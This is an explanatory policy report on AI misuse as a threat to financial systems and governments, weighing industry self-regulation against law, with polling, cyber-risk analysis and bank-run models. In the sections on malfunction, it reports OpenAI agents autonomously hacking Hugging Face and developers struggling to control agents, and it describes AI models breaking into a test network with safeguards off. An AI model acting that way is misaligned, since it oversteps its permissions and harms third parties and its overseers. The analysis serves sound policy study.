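# AI misuse as a threat to economies and governments, and whether the industry can regulate itself

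## What the dispute is about and the terms it uses

People can use artificial intelligence (AI) to break into computers, imitate voices, write propaganda in many languages and run frauds that once needed a large staff. Central banks, researchers and politicians warn that such uses could set off a financial crisis, corrupt an election or help someone seize power. The dispute is about whether misuse of AI can destabilise an economy or a government, and whether the public can rely on the AI industry to prevent this with rules it writes for itself.

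How serious the danger is and whether companies can regulate themselves are separate questions. People who think the danger is slight may still want a law because they think companies should not assess their own work, while people who think it is grave may prefer to leave the rules to the companies because they think officials cannot inspect systems they do not understand. President Donald Trump made roughly this last argument on 29 September 2026, after he and the leaders of six US companies signed a voluntary safety pledge, the White House Accord. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump said outsiders would find it very hard to "get into these models" because they are so complex.

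### Misuse, malfunction and side effects

Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm. The user may be a thief, a foreign intelligence service, a government acting against its own citizens, or an employee of the company that built the system. In a malfunction, the system does damage that nobody asked it to do. In a side effect, the system works and the customer uses it honestly, but someone is still harmed, as when a firm replaces its clerks with software or investors who overpaid for AI shares panic.

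Malfunction and side effects both made news in 2026. In July a swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) belonging to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Lawyers suing OpenAI argue that the agents' autonomy is no defence. If no person directed the attack, it was a malfunction, however much it looked like a deliberate crime. Olson (2026) recounted in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* that four leading US developers endorsed a possible pause in AI development in September, and that markets around the world dipped the following Monday. The dip was a side effect and involved no attack. Investors were working out what would happen to economies if one of their few reliable sources of growth slowed.

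Officials often put all three kinds of harm into one warning. A central bank is responsible for financial stability whatever the threat, so its staff care more about where the damage would occur than about whether anyone intended it. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators for the G20 economies, discussed cyberattacks and fraud alongside banks' reliance on a few technology suppliers in its 2024 report on AI. The harms also overlap technically, because a model that can break into a network unprompted could probably do it for a paying customer. In the first hours of an incident, the victims may not know which has happened. Company lawyers combine the categories too. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, told prospective shareholders that "errors, misalignment, or security exploits may result in real-world consequences", which covers a defect, a system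 pursuing aims its makers did not intend, and an intruder.

Mixing these problems makes it harder to draw conclusions, because their remedies differ. A company can act against misuse by refusing dangerous requests, checking who its customers are, watching accounts for signs of crime and guarding its models from theft. These measures don't help a clerk who has lost a job, so a forecast of mass unemployment is not evidence that companies police misuse badly. The Hugging Face hack is stronger evidence, but it bears mainly on whether a developer controls its own systems, and only indirectly on what criminals can do with them.

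### When harm counts as destabilising

Destabilising an economy or a government means causing harm that spreads beyond its first victims until the economy or government can no longer do its basic work. In practice, an event counts as destabilising if the harm reaches people who had no dealings with the original victim and interrupts something they all depend on, or if it stops the state from making payments, governing or transferring power lawfully. A crime or scandal that does neither is not destabilising, however serious it is.

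The size of the initial loss is a poor guide to whether an attack meets the test. Suppose a criminal clones a finance director's voice and persuades an employee to wire away $25 million. This theft does not meet the test, because the harm is confined to the company. An attacker who uses an AI system to disable a firm that processes payments for several hundred banks does far wider damage, even if the firm itself loses less than $25 million. Shops cannot take cards, employers cannot pay wages, and depositors start to withdraw their money from banks that nobody attacked, so this attack meets the test.

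The test is harder to apply to politics. A fake video that costs a candidate some votes wrongs the candidate and the voters, but it becomes destabilising if officials can no longer establish who won, or if the loser uses the confusion to stay in office. If a fake swings a close election and nobody finds out, power changes hands on schedule and the state keeps working, although the voters were deceived. Slow damage is hard to judge for the same reason, because trust in elections may decline over ten years without the government ceasing to function on any one day. The test works best on sudden events, and anyone applying it to gradual ones should acknowledge this first.

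The word "can" also needs care. Almost any disaster can happen, so a government or an investor learns very little from hearing only that AI misuse can cause one. They need some idea of how likely the harm is and how much AI adds to what attackers could already do with older tools.

### From a company's own policy to statute

Under self-regulation, companies write, apply and enforce their own rules, individually or through an industry body. Under co-regulation, industry helps to write or apply the rules, but a public authority can enforce them.

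| Arrangement | Who writes the rules | Who can act on a breach | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company's policy | The company | The company | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy |
| Joint pledge | Several companies, often with a government as host | Each company, for itself | The White House Accord |
| Industry body | The members | The body, if its members give it the power | The Frontier Model Forum, which AI developers founded in 2023 |
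| Co-regulation | Industry, with official approval | The industry body and a public authority | The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which polices US brokers under a federal agency |
| Statute | A legislature | Regulators and courts | California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act |

The White House Accord is a joint pledge, even though a president signed it. Trump called it "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it. Its signers also leave room for legislation. The accord states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Few supporters of self-regulation, in turn, would leave it to companies to deal with people who misuse AI. Hacking and fraud are already crimes, and Trump named the Justice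 Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would catch bad actors. The dispute is about what duties AI makers should have, and most people involved want something between pure self-regulation and full government control.

People who lean towards voluntary rules often base their case on what is achievable. An essay in City Journal, a magazine of the conservative Manhattan Institute, recommended self-regulation as the path with "the best prospect for sensible measures". *A high voltage vision to regulate AI*, from the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), discussed SB 1047, a Californian bill that originally proposed a state division to set and enforce standards for AI developers. It argued that Republican opposition and industry lobbying would block anything similar in Congress, but that a self-regulatory model might pass. That argument could be right even if a law would work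 better. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomed the accord as in many ways a positive step towards a self-regulatory standard, but held that it left other questions about governing frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) unanswered.

Others accept a large role for industry but want someone outside it to hold the power to punish. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that the accord needs binding enforcement or federal oversight. According to Brookings' *With AI we need both competition and safety*, some firms will cut corners for profit and leave society to bear the harm unless enforceable standards apply to everyone. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objected that the accord lets the companies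 define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

Beier and MacCarthy (2026), in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, asked Congress to legislate. They complained that political and industry leaders had swung between promoting AI, leaving it wholly to industry, and demanding official approval before powerful systems reach the market. Rubenstein (2026), in *The Myth of Inevitability*, argued that if Congress will not legislate, the states have a political opening to protect their citizens and perhaps a moral duty to do so.

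Some calls for AI regulation come from the companies themselves, and some of the companies' critics oppose those calls. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed new regulation. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, has dismissed such proposals as regulatory capture, meaning that an industry steers its regulator to serve its own interests. He and others argue that a slowdown arranged by the leading developers could preserve their lead. Olson also quoted the investor Gavin Baker, who thought Amodei was sincere but added, "I do not want a few humans in control of intelligence." People who share that worry see the AI companies as possible misusers, and think a rule that strengthens the largest of them may add to the danger.

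### A short history

The modern argument began with *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a February 2018 report in which Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and colleagues sorted the threats into digital, physical and political ones and suggested that researchers consider the risks of some work before publishing it. OpenAI tried this a year later with GPT-2, a program that generated fluent text. Fearing misuse, it first released only a small version, then larger ones in stages, and the full model in November 2019, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI alone made the rule, applied it and decided when to lift it. In July 2023 seven companies gave the White House a set of joint safety pledges. Wheeler (2023), in *Supreme Court's major questions doctrine and AI regulation*, saw reason for optimism in the pledges and described the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer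 protection agency, as responsible for enforcing them. *How to avoid repeating the self-regulatory fallacy with AI*, published by Tech Policy Press, argued that companies' safety tests lose much of their value unless independent experts validate them. The 2026 accord, which followed the Hugging Face hack and the September calls for a slowdown, provides for outside auditors, but Trump's list of agencies that would deal with bad actors left out the Federal Trade Commission. The federal government had still not made the companies' joint promises into law.

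### Whether the public trusts the companies

In the United States, where the most useful recent surveys come from, self-regulation does not start with public consent, though polls cannot show whether AI companies deserve trust. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 45% of adults said they had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies and 29% said "not so much", a total of 74%. Another 21% had some trust and 3% had a lot. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reports that the pollsters questioned 1,202 people from 24 to 27 September 2026, with a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points. The results came out the day after the accord, but the interviews ended two days before it, so the figures do not measure the public's reaction to it.

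Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a larger survey, found less distrust. From 17 to 23 February, Pew asked 5,119 adults how confident they were in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 59% had not too much confidence or none, the same share as in 2024. The 15-point gap between the polls may come from the wording, since people can dislike executives and still expect decent work from their firms. It may also come from events in the seven months between the polls, which included the Hugging Face hack. Neither poll included a direct question about self-regulation. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reported on one that did, in which 82% of voters said they did not trust tech executives to regulate AI. YouGov ran that survey for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a think tank, and because of its age it is a baseline at best.

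Distrust of the government on AI is even more common than distrust of companies. Pew found that 67% of respondents had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. The share rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats and people who lean Democratic, but fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans and people who lean Republican. The presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican between the two surveys, so many respondents were probably judging the people in office as much as the idea of regulation.

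Yet large majorities want rules. In the Quinnipiac survey, 86% supported requiring AI developers to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9% opposed it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 adult citizens in February and March, and 65% said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) surveyed 5,154 adults in July and August and found that 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans supported strict regulation. The Rutgers result deserves less weight because the survey used an online panel instead of a random sample. Respondents also judged whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, and their average score was 48%. People's support for regulation in general is weak evidence of which regulation they would choose.

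The public also conflates different harms. When Quinnipiac made people choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% about autonomous agents doing so. But in the Associated Press-NORC poll behind Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), about eight in ten adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many said the same of protecting workers. The public alarm that politicians cite may therefore be about unemployment.

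### The order of the questions

A careful judge would begin with the threat and consider each route to harm separately: attacks on banks, fraud, false information, election interference and seizures of power. For each route, the judge would ask what sequence of failures it requires, what has already happened and how much AI contributed. The answers determine how much assurance to demand from the industry. A voluntary rule that fails one time in ten may be tolerable if failure means a burst of fraud, but intolerable if it means a country's payments stop. The judge would then ask whether the companies have reason to restrain themselves, what they have promised, whether they kept their word when caution cost them money, and whether the outsiders who check them are independent. Last, the judge would compare self-regulation with law. Legislators and regulators fail too, so the faults of self-regulation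 count against it only if some available alternative would do better.

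## Judging the threat from cyberattacks on banks and shared technology

Financial authorities have ranked cyberattacks first among the dangers of frontier AI. In a July 2026 Bulletin, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, described banks and payment systems as among the most targeted and most interconnected parts of the economy. They depend on long chains of software and outside suppliers, so a weakness in one common product can affect many institutions at once.

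A cyberattack on banks becomes a crisis only if several things happen in order. Someone finds a flaw in software that banks rely on, and an attacker uses it before the banks repair it. A payment or cloud service fails as a result, many banks stop operating at once, and customers and markets then lose confidence. AI has affected some of these steps much more than others.

### From a flaw to a crisis

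AI has clearly sped up the discovery of flaws. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which watches for dangers across the EU's financial system, concluded in *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) that frontier models can find large numbers of vulnerabilities, many of them severe, but acknowledged that data on the models' use in the real world were limited. Richard Horne, who heads Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said that the developers of the Linux kernel had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month, as Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. The kernel is the core of an operating system that many servers run. The figure gives a sense of the scale of discovery, which is alarming, but it is also reassuring because it counts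 repairs. Attackers can't exploit a flaw if the software's maker finds it first and users install the repair in time.

The second event is a race between attackers and the people who install patches. A bank can't install every patch on the day it appears, because a hasty change may break the systems it was meant to protect. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that Dave Chismon, a senior technical official at the NCSC, argued in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. The defenders' head start also depends on how soon criminals get comparable tools. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found in 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best models by six to ten months in cyber ability.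 A later comparison showed a narrower gap, though AISI cautioned that the comparison did not predict whether open-weight models would match the latest jumps in ability. Banks should probably plan on having months, not years, to prepare for each advance.

Although many new flaws had been found, Martin reported on 22 September that patching was at a record level and attacks had not risen comparably. On 3 November officials still saw no matching rise in exploitation. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes a blog post of 24 November in which the NCSC said that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. Attackers were combining freely available hacking software with cheap open models, or with access bought from illegal resellers. The agency added that none of the weaknesses they exploited was new, and that the tools gave a typical attacker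 no new capability. So far, criminals seem to be using AI to do familiar things faster and more often. A bank that keeps up with basic security can still stop much of this, although it has less room for error.

Getting into a network is also different from stopping a service. A thief or spy usually wants the payment system to keep working. Extortionists and hostile states are more likely to cause an outage, since it gives extortionists something to bargain with and may be a hostile state's whole purpose. The NCSC judged in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI was unlikely to change hostile actors' goals fundamentally but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. To cause an outage, an intruder must reach critical systems before anyone notices and must also defeat the backups. Banks can interrupt such an attack by separating critical systems from ordinary office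 networks and by employing people to watch for intruders at night and at weekends.

The failure of a cloud company or payment processor may stop every bank that depends on it, even banks with excellent security. A second supplier keeps the failure from stopping the banks, provided they have practised switching to it and the two suppliers do not share the same weakness.

Even then, a bank can stop operating and remain solvent. Most customers who cannot pay by card for an afternoon will wait if they believe their money is safe. Central banks can lend to banks that are short of cash, and deposit insurance gives small savers less reason to panic. The main danger is a long outage. After several days, firms cannot settle debts, and rumours, which can start a bank run even without an outage, become more believable. Damaged records would be worse than an outage, because a bank cannot simply reopen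 if it cannot establish who owns what. Fast recovery from clean backups is therefore the last technical means of keeping a serious disruption from becoming a crisis.

The risk of a crisis depends on the likelihoods of all these steps multiplied together. If AI made successful intrusions ten times as common and nothing else changed, crises would become ten times as common. If banks meanwhile halved the share of intrusions that stop a service, the increase would be fivefold. Evidence that AI finds flaws faster is therefore a reason to expect more danger, but to estimate how much more, we also need evidence about the later steps, where data are much scarcer.

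### Ten banks and one provider

A simple example shows why regulators worry so much about shared suppliers. Suppose ten banks each have a 1% chance of a serious outage in any year. If each bank runs its own systems, we can assume that an outage at one doesn't make an outage at another more likely. But if all ten rely on a single provider with the same 1% chance of failing, they all stop when it fails.

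| In a given year | Ten independent systems | One shared provider |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of banks that stop | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance that at least one bank stops | 9.6% | 1% |
| Chance that two or more stop | 0.43% | 1% |
| Chance that all ten stop | 1 in 100 billion billion | 1% |

With independent systems, the chance that all ten banks get through the year without an outage is 0.99^10, or about 90.4%, so the chance of at least one outage is about 9.6%. The chance that all ten stop in the same year is 0.01^10, which is effectively zero. With a shared provider, all ten stop in the same year about once a century.

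Each bank faces the same 1% risk in both versions, so a manager who looks only at his own bank sees no difference. He may even have good reason to prefer the shared provider, because a large cloud company can afford better security than a small bank. If the provider's chance of failure is 0.1%, every bank that moves to it becomes ten times safer. But all ten would still stop together about once in a thousand years, so the banks' sensible choices create a risk that the country did not have before. The International Monetary Fund's *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector* (2026) cites limited private incentives to manage cyber risk as one reason for governments to take part. Those incentives are limited partly because no single bank bears the cost of a general stoppage.

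Real attacks don't fit either column exactly. In the example, failures happen by chance, but an attacker chooses a target and may choose the shared provider because so many banks depend on it. Separate systems also aren't independent if they contain the same software, since an attacker who finds one flaw can try it on all ten banks, and AI agents can work on all ten at once. Both points suggest that the left-hand column is too optimistic. But large providers usually spread their services over many sites, so a failure might not stop every customer, and it may last an hour instead of a week.

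### What financial authorities know and what they infer

On 28 August 2026 Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, wrote to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors as chair of the Financial Stability Board (FSB). In a press release about the letter, the FSB (2026) called the effect of frontier AI on cyber risk the most immediate concern about the technology. Bailey wrote that frontier AI may be able "materially to alter the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk". *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that he thought this could undermine confidence across the whole market, especially because financial firms rely on a few outside companies for so many services.

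The concentration of suppliers already exists, but Bailey presented the loss of confidence as a judgement about what might follow. His recommendations address the later steps of the chain. He told firms to prepare for disruption at several institutions at once and make sure they could rebuild critical systems from "bare metal", meaning machines with no software installed. He also asked governments to support the safe release of AI models as a priority, so he did not see release as a matter for developers alone. Phoebe Seers of Reuters reported his warning that many countries have no systems to manage the deployment of advanced models.

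The BIS reasoned similarly that, because banks are heavily targeted and closely connected, a sharp increase in attackers' abilities could have consequences well beyond any single institution. The IMF worried most about the "blast radius" of a breach, meaning how much damage it can do as it spreads. Neither argument depends on AI inventing a new kind of attack, since a familiar one would be enough if it reached more firms before anyone could respond.

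The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report*, published on 26 November 2026, contains a firmer judgement. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the whole UK financial system, concluded that recent advances in AI were making cyber and operational risks a more prominent threat to stability. It pointed to more sophisticated AI agents, better open-weight models and recent incidents in which developers had trouble controlling their agents. It also thought that shared technologies and providers were tying financial firms more closely together. In July the Bank had already judged that frontier AI had increased these risks. The committee also found in November that the UK financial system had been resilient through months of volatile markets. That is evidence of strength against financial shocks, but it is little help in judging how the system would cope if a cloud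 provider went down for three days.

Financial firms share the concern. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) cites research by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, another UK regulator, in which 88% of responding firms expected frontier AI's cyber capabilities to have a moderate or high impact on their risks over two years. This shows what firms are preparing for, but it is a survey of expectations, and firms that have read the regulators' warnings may be repeating them.

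These warnings are not fully independent, because Bailey leads both the FSB and the Bank of England, and the authorities read each other's work and the same tests of AI models. Their agreement still shows that well-informed people find the chain plausible, but none of them has yet identified an AI-assisted attack that completed it.

### An AI model against a defended network

On 1 December 2026, AISI published new evidence about the early steps. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated company network, without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. Unlike AISI's earlier test networks, Zero Energy had no weaknesses deliberately added for the models to find.

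The break-ins were also cheap. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The five hours in the headline refers to the fastest run, which cost about $50. Progress has been very fast since the spring. In April, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to finish an older, weakly defended test network, which it did in only 3 of 10 attempts.

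Twelve successes in twelve attempts leave little doubt that the model can beat this network. A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed twelve times in a row only about one time in twenty. It is less clear how well the result carries over to a bank. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes the test's limits. Zero Energy had automated security controls but no security team to notice an intruder and respond. A setup error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, as if an attacker already had a foothold. The network was smaller than most companies' networks and had no cloud systems or real users, so there were fewer ways in but also less to search. AISI therefore did not learn whether the models could avoid detection, stay inside a live network or do real damage there. An attack would have to do real damage, at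 least, to cause a financial crisis.

AISI also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, the training and filters that normally make them refuse to help with hacking. This was the right way to measure ability, but the result does not show what a member of the public can do with the product. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards and keeps a more permissive version for approved security specialists. How closely the test reflects what a real attacker could do therefore depends partly on how well OpenAI's safeguards and customer checks work. Criminals who obtain an equally capable open-weight model would not face those safeguards or checks.

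In another test, described in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security firm Irregular tried the model on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 39% of the challenges that Irregular rated hard, against 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, which Irregular calls Elite, even though GPT-6 Astra beat Zero Energy every time.

Low success rates are less reassuring than they used to be, though. Suppose a model breaks into a well-defended bank once in a hundred attempts, at $168 per attempt. A thousand attempts would cost $168,000 and yield about ten break-ins, at roughly $17,000 each. The 1% rate is invented, and the calculation ignores the alarms that 990 failures would set off. Alert bank staff would notice the campaign long before it ended, so the absence of a security team is the test's most important limitation.

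### The evidence for resilience

The same abilities also help people who defend networks. Liz Oakes, a Bank of England policymaker, said AI could be a "double-edged sword", noting that firms can use it to map their own systems and find weaknesses and hidden dependencies. Since July the Bank has run a forum in which financial institutions with access to advanced models exchange information with regulators and the NCSC. Early access to such models gives defenders time to repair flaws before attackers have equivalent tools, and AI companies can grant it voluntarily. Chismon may be right that attackers will benefit more, but his argument was about how freely each side can act, which can change as banks learn to test and install repairs faster.

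Ordinary precautions also still matter a great deal. In the summer of 2026, AI models from OpenAI, Meta, Google and Anthropic got into real systems during security tests. Martin reported in September that most of these intrusions took only simple methods, such as logging in with exposed credentials. A bank can fix weaknesses like these without advanced AI of its own. This helps a careful bank more than it helps the financial system, because a shared provider that neglects basic precautions could expose all its customers at once.

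Repairs are coming faster as well. Horne said that major technology providers were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update. But patching too quickly can cause an outage, even if it prevents an attack. Muncaster reported that Bailey urged firms to prepare for more vulnerabilities and faster patching, and for new operational problems if their testing and recovery processes could not adapt.

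British regulators are now trying to learn more about the later steps, where there is the least experience to draw on. In October an industry group simulated the loss of a global cloud provider, and the authorities scheduled a December exercise on how they would coordinate if several AI-related incidents happened at once. In 2027 the Bank will include frontier AI in a stress test of how firms restore their services and what a prolonged disruption would do to financial stability. Until such tests produce results, any assessment of the danger of a crisis by this route rests on strong evidence that AI can find flaws and break into networks, some evidence that criminals have begun to use it, and informed judgement about everything after that. This is too little to support a numerical forecast of a crisis, but enough to justify precautions against a rare and very damaging event, including precautions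 by the companies that decide who may use the most capable models.

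## Judging the threat from false information, fraud and automated trading

Someone might be able to cause a financial crisis by frightening a bank's customers into withdrawing their money, without breaking into its computers. AI has made convincing rumours easy to produce. Financial firms also use AI to trade, which may change how markets respond to a shock, deliberate or not. Fraudsters use many of the same tools for smaller aims, so the question for fraud is whether a great many thefts can add up to a crisis.

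### How a false story can break a sound bank

Banks let customers withdraw deposits at any time but lend most of the money for years. Suppose a bank has 100 depositors with $1 each. It keeps $25 in cash and has made loans worth $85, so its assets of $110 exceed its debts by $10. If the borrowers repay on schedule, every depositor is safe.

The bank can use its cash to pay the first 25 people who withdraw. To pay more, it must sell loans quickly, and buyers who know this may offer only 60% of what the loans are worth. To pay 40 people, the bank must raise another 15 by selling loans worth 25. The loss of 10 uses up its cushion and leaves loans worth 60 to cover the 60 remaining deposits. If one more person withdraws, the bank can no longer repay everyone who stayed, however long they wait. After 76 withdrawals it has nothing left to sell, and the last 24 depositors get nothing.

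A depositor's best choice therefore depends on what she expects the others to do. If she expects only a few to withdraw their money, she can safely leave hers in the bank. If she expects a rush, she should try to withdraw first, even if she knows the bank was sound that morning. When enough depositors reason this way, their withdrawals cause the bank to fail. The economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig set out this logic in 1983. It makes false stories dangerous, because people who don't believe a story may still withdraw their money if they think others believe it.

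On an ordinary day, perhaps 10 customers withdraw money for reasons unrelated to any rumour. To make the bank fail, a rumour must frighten others into withdrawing too. How many others depends on how the bank can raise money once its cash runs out.

| Source of money beyond the 25 in cash | Withdrawals the bank survives | Share of the other 90 customers a rumour must frighten |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 18% |
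| Selling loans at 50% of their value | 35 | 29% |
| Selling loans at 60% of their value | 40 | 34% |
| Selling loans at 80% of their value | 65 | 62% |
| Borrowing 90% of the loans' value from the central bank | 100 | No share is enough |

With the central bank's help, the bank can borrow 76.5 against its loans without selling any, which together with its cash is enough to pay everyone. Once depositors know this, they have no reason to run. Deposit insurance instead reduces the number of people who have anything to fear. If it fully covers 70 of the 100 depositors and they trust it, only 30 have a reason to run. If all 30 leave and 7 insured customers make ordinary withdrawals, the bank loses 37 deposits and still survives at the 60% price.

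Deposit insurance does little for a bank whose customers mostly hold more than the insured limit, and a central bank loan may take too long to arrange. Neither makes an insolvent bank solvent. If the bank's loans were really worth 70, it would have 95 to cover debts of 100, and a rumour that it could not repay everyone would be true.

### What rumours have done so far

The most widely reported estimate of the danger comes from a February 2025 British study by Say No to Disinfo, a research company, and Fenimore Harper, a communications firm. They polled 500 UK residents about AI-generated stories and posts suggesting that a bank's customers might lose their money. Tech Monitor reports that 60.8% said they were likely to move their money after seeing such material (33.6% extremely likely and 27.2% somewhat likely). The researchers estimated that £10 of targeted advertising could shift up to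 £1 million in deposits.

These are stated intentions, and saying "somewhat likely" in a survey takes much less effort than moving a bank account. The researchers also projected that 1,000 advertisements could prompt at least 405 people to act, a response of about 40%, which is far higher than online sellers would expect. If this is the calculation behind the £1 million figure, each person would move about £2,500, far below the £85,000 that UK deposit insurance then covered, so most of them would have had no financial reason to withdraw it.

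If instead one viewer in 1,000 acted, moving £1 billion would take about 405 million views, or roughly six for every person in the country, at a cost of about £4 million. A hostile state could afford that but could hardly do it unnoticed. The study is better evidence that bank rumours alarm people than that £10 can drain a bank's deposits. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, classed the threat as a hazard in its AI incident monitor because no run had occurred (OECD's *AI-Driven Fake News Could Trigger Bank Runs, UK Study Warns* (2025)).

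The real run on Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) offers better evidence, although AI did not cause it. SVB, which served technology start-ups in California, failed on 10 March 2023. Its customers had withdrawn $42 billion in 24 hours, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI-generated content raises risks of more bank runs, UK study shows* (2025). They had good reason to worry, because about 94% of the bank's deposits were above the insurance limit and its bonds had lost value as interest rates rose. Many of the customers also knew each other.

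In *Social Media as a Bank Run Catalyst*, Cookson, Fox and colleagues (2023) asked whether Twitter made the episode worse for other banks. They collected about 5.4 million posts about US banks since January 2020 and measured how much people had discussed each bank before the run. Hourly figures for withdrawals were not readily available, so they used falls in share prices instead. In the August 2025 revision, banks with high exposure to Twitter lost 4.3 percentage points more of their stock market value. They also lost more deposits that quarter if they had the usual weaknesses, such as many uninsured customers.

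Cookson and colleagues also found that the amount of attention mattered, especially when users widely reposted messages, but that negative sentiment did not amplify the risk. Their June 2023 draft had put the loss at 6.6 points for the most exposed third of banks and linked negative posts to immediate falls in share prices, so the details depend on the method. If the later result is right, an attacker gains more by getting people to talk about a weak bank than by making the message more frightening. AI can help draw that attention by running thousands of accounts that repost one another. But the attacker still needs a weak bank, and a true story about its losses might work as well as a false one.

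The authorities stopped the panic with the tools in the example. Two days after SVB failed, the US government guaranteed all the bank's deposits, and the Federal Reserve offered other banks loans against the full face value of their bonds. A rumour that forced a government to do this would be costly even if no other bank failed.

False news has moved share prices too, though only briefly. On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Barack Obama. The Dow Jones index fell by about 1%, and the companies in the S&P 500 index lost roughly $136 billion in market value. Prices recovered within about five minutes. On 22 May 2023, a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon, probably made with AI, spread on Twitter. The S&P 500 fell by about 0.3% and again recovered within minutes.

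The older hoax didn't use AI but did more damage, probably because it came from a news agency that traders trusted. The two cases suggest, but don't prove, that a believable source matters more than a realistic picture. The market recovered quickly both times because reporters could look at the building to check the claim, and because investors who doubted the news could profit by buying cheap shares. Anyone who sold at the bottom still lost money, and an attacker who had bet on a fall could have made some.

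A bank may not recover from a false rumour as easily as a share price does. Most investors are back where they started once the price rebounds, but a bank that has sold its loans at 60% of their value cannot undo the sale when the rumour is disproved.

### Whether AI makes crises faster

Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, argue that AI adds no new basic cause of crises. The causes remain excessive borrowing, a rush for cash in bad times and the difficulty of seeing who is in trouble. They think AI makes crises faster and more severe, while probably making ordinary days calmer.

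In the model, many investors must each decide whether to run or stay. An investor who stays pays c, and receives b only if there is no crisis. An investor who runs pays and receives nothing. A crisis occurs if the share of investors who run exceeds the share the system can survive losing. AI affects investors' behaviour in three ways. It gives them better information, so fewer misjudge the system's strength and run or stay by mistake. This makes their behaviour all-or-nothing. Shared data and similar software also lead them to act together. Finally, AI lets them get out faster than they could without it.

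The effect of speed has a simple formula. Let μ be the share of investors that use AI and p the chance that a human who tries to run gets out in time. AI investors always get out. A run then occurs if the system's resilience is below

θ* = (c/b) × [(1 − μ)p + μ].

Suppose c/b is 0.5 and p is 0.6. With only human investors, θ* is 0.30, so a market that can survive losing 35% of its investors is safe. If half the investors use AI, θ* rises to 0.40. The same market is then vulnerable, even though nobody has borrowed more or made a worse loan, because fewer investors are too slow to get out.

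This result depends heavily on how slow humans are. If p is already 0.95, going from no AI to all AI raises θ* only from 0.475 to 0.50. SVB's customers used phones and computers to withdraw $42 billion in a day, so much of the acceleration in bank withdrawals may have happened already. AI would probably add more speed in markets where people still negotiate trades or approve them by hand.

The assumption of better information is also in some tension with Danielsson and Uthemann's warning that AI is least reliable in a crisis, because every crisis differs from the past ones in its training data. They acknowledge that AI's advantage in prediction may not extend to unprecedented events. If it doesn't, AI investors might run from a sound system by mistake. That is frightening for other reasons, but the model's prediction that either everyone stays or everyone runs would be less certain.

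Researchers have begun to test the assumption that AI investors act together. Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's top bank supervisor, warned that generative AI could "lead to herding behavior and the concentration of risk", as quoted in *AI's Speed Presents Risks to Financial Markets* (Treasury & Risk, 2025). Hansen and Lee found less herding than he feared in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025). They gave language models a classic experiment in which each investor has some private information and can see what others did. The models followed their own information 61–97% of the time, against 46–51% for the financial professionals in the original experiment, according to *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026). But Hansen and Lee could induce the models to herd by changing the setting.

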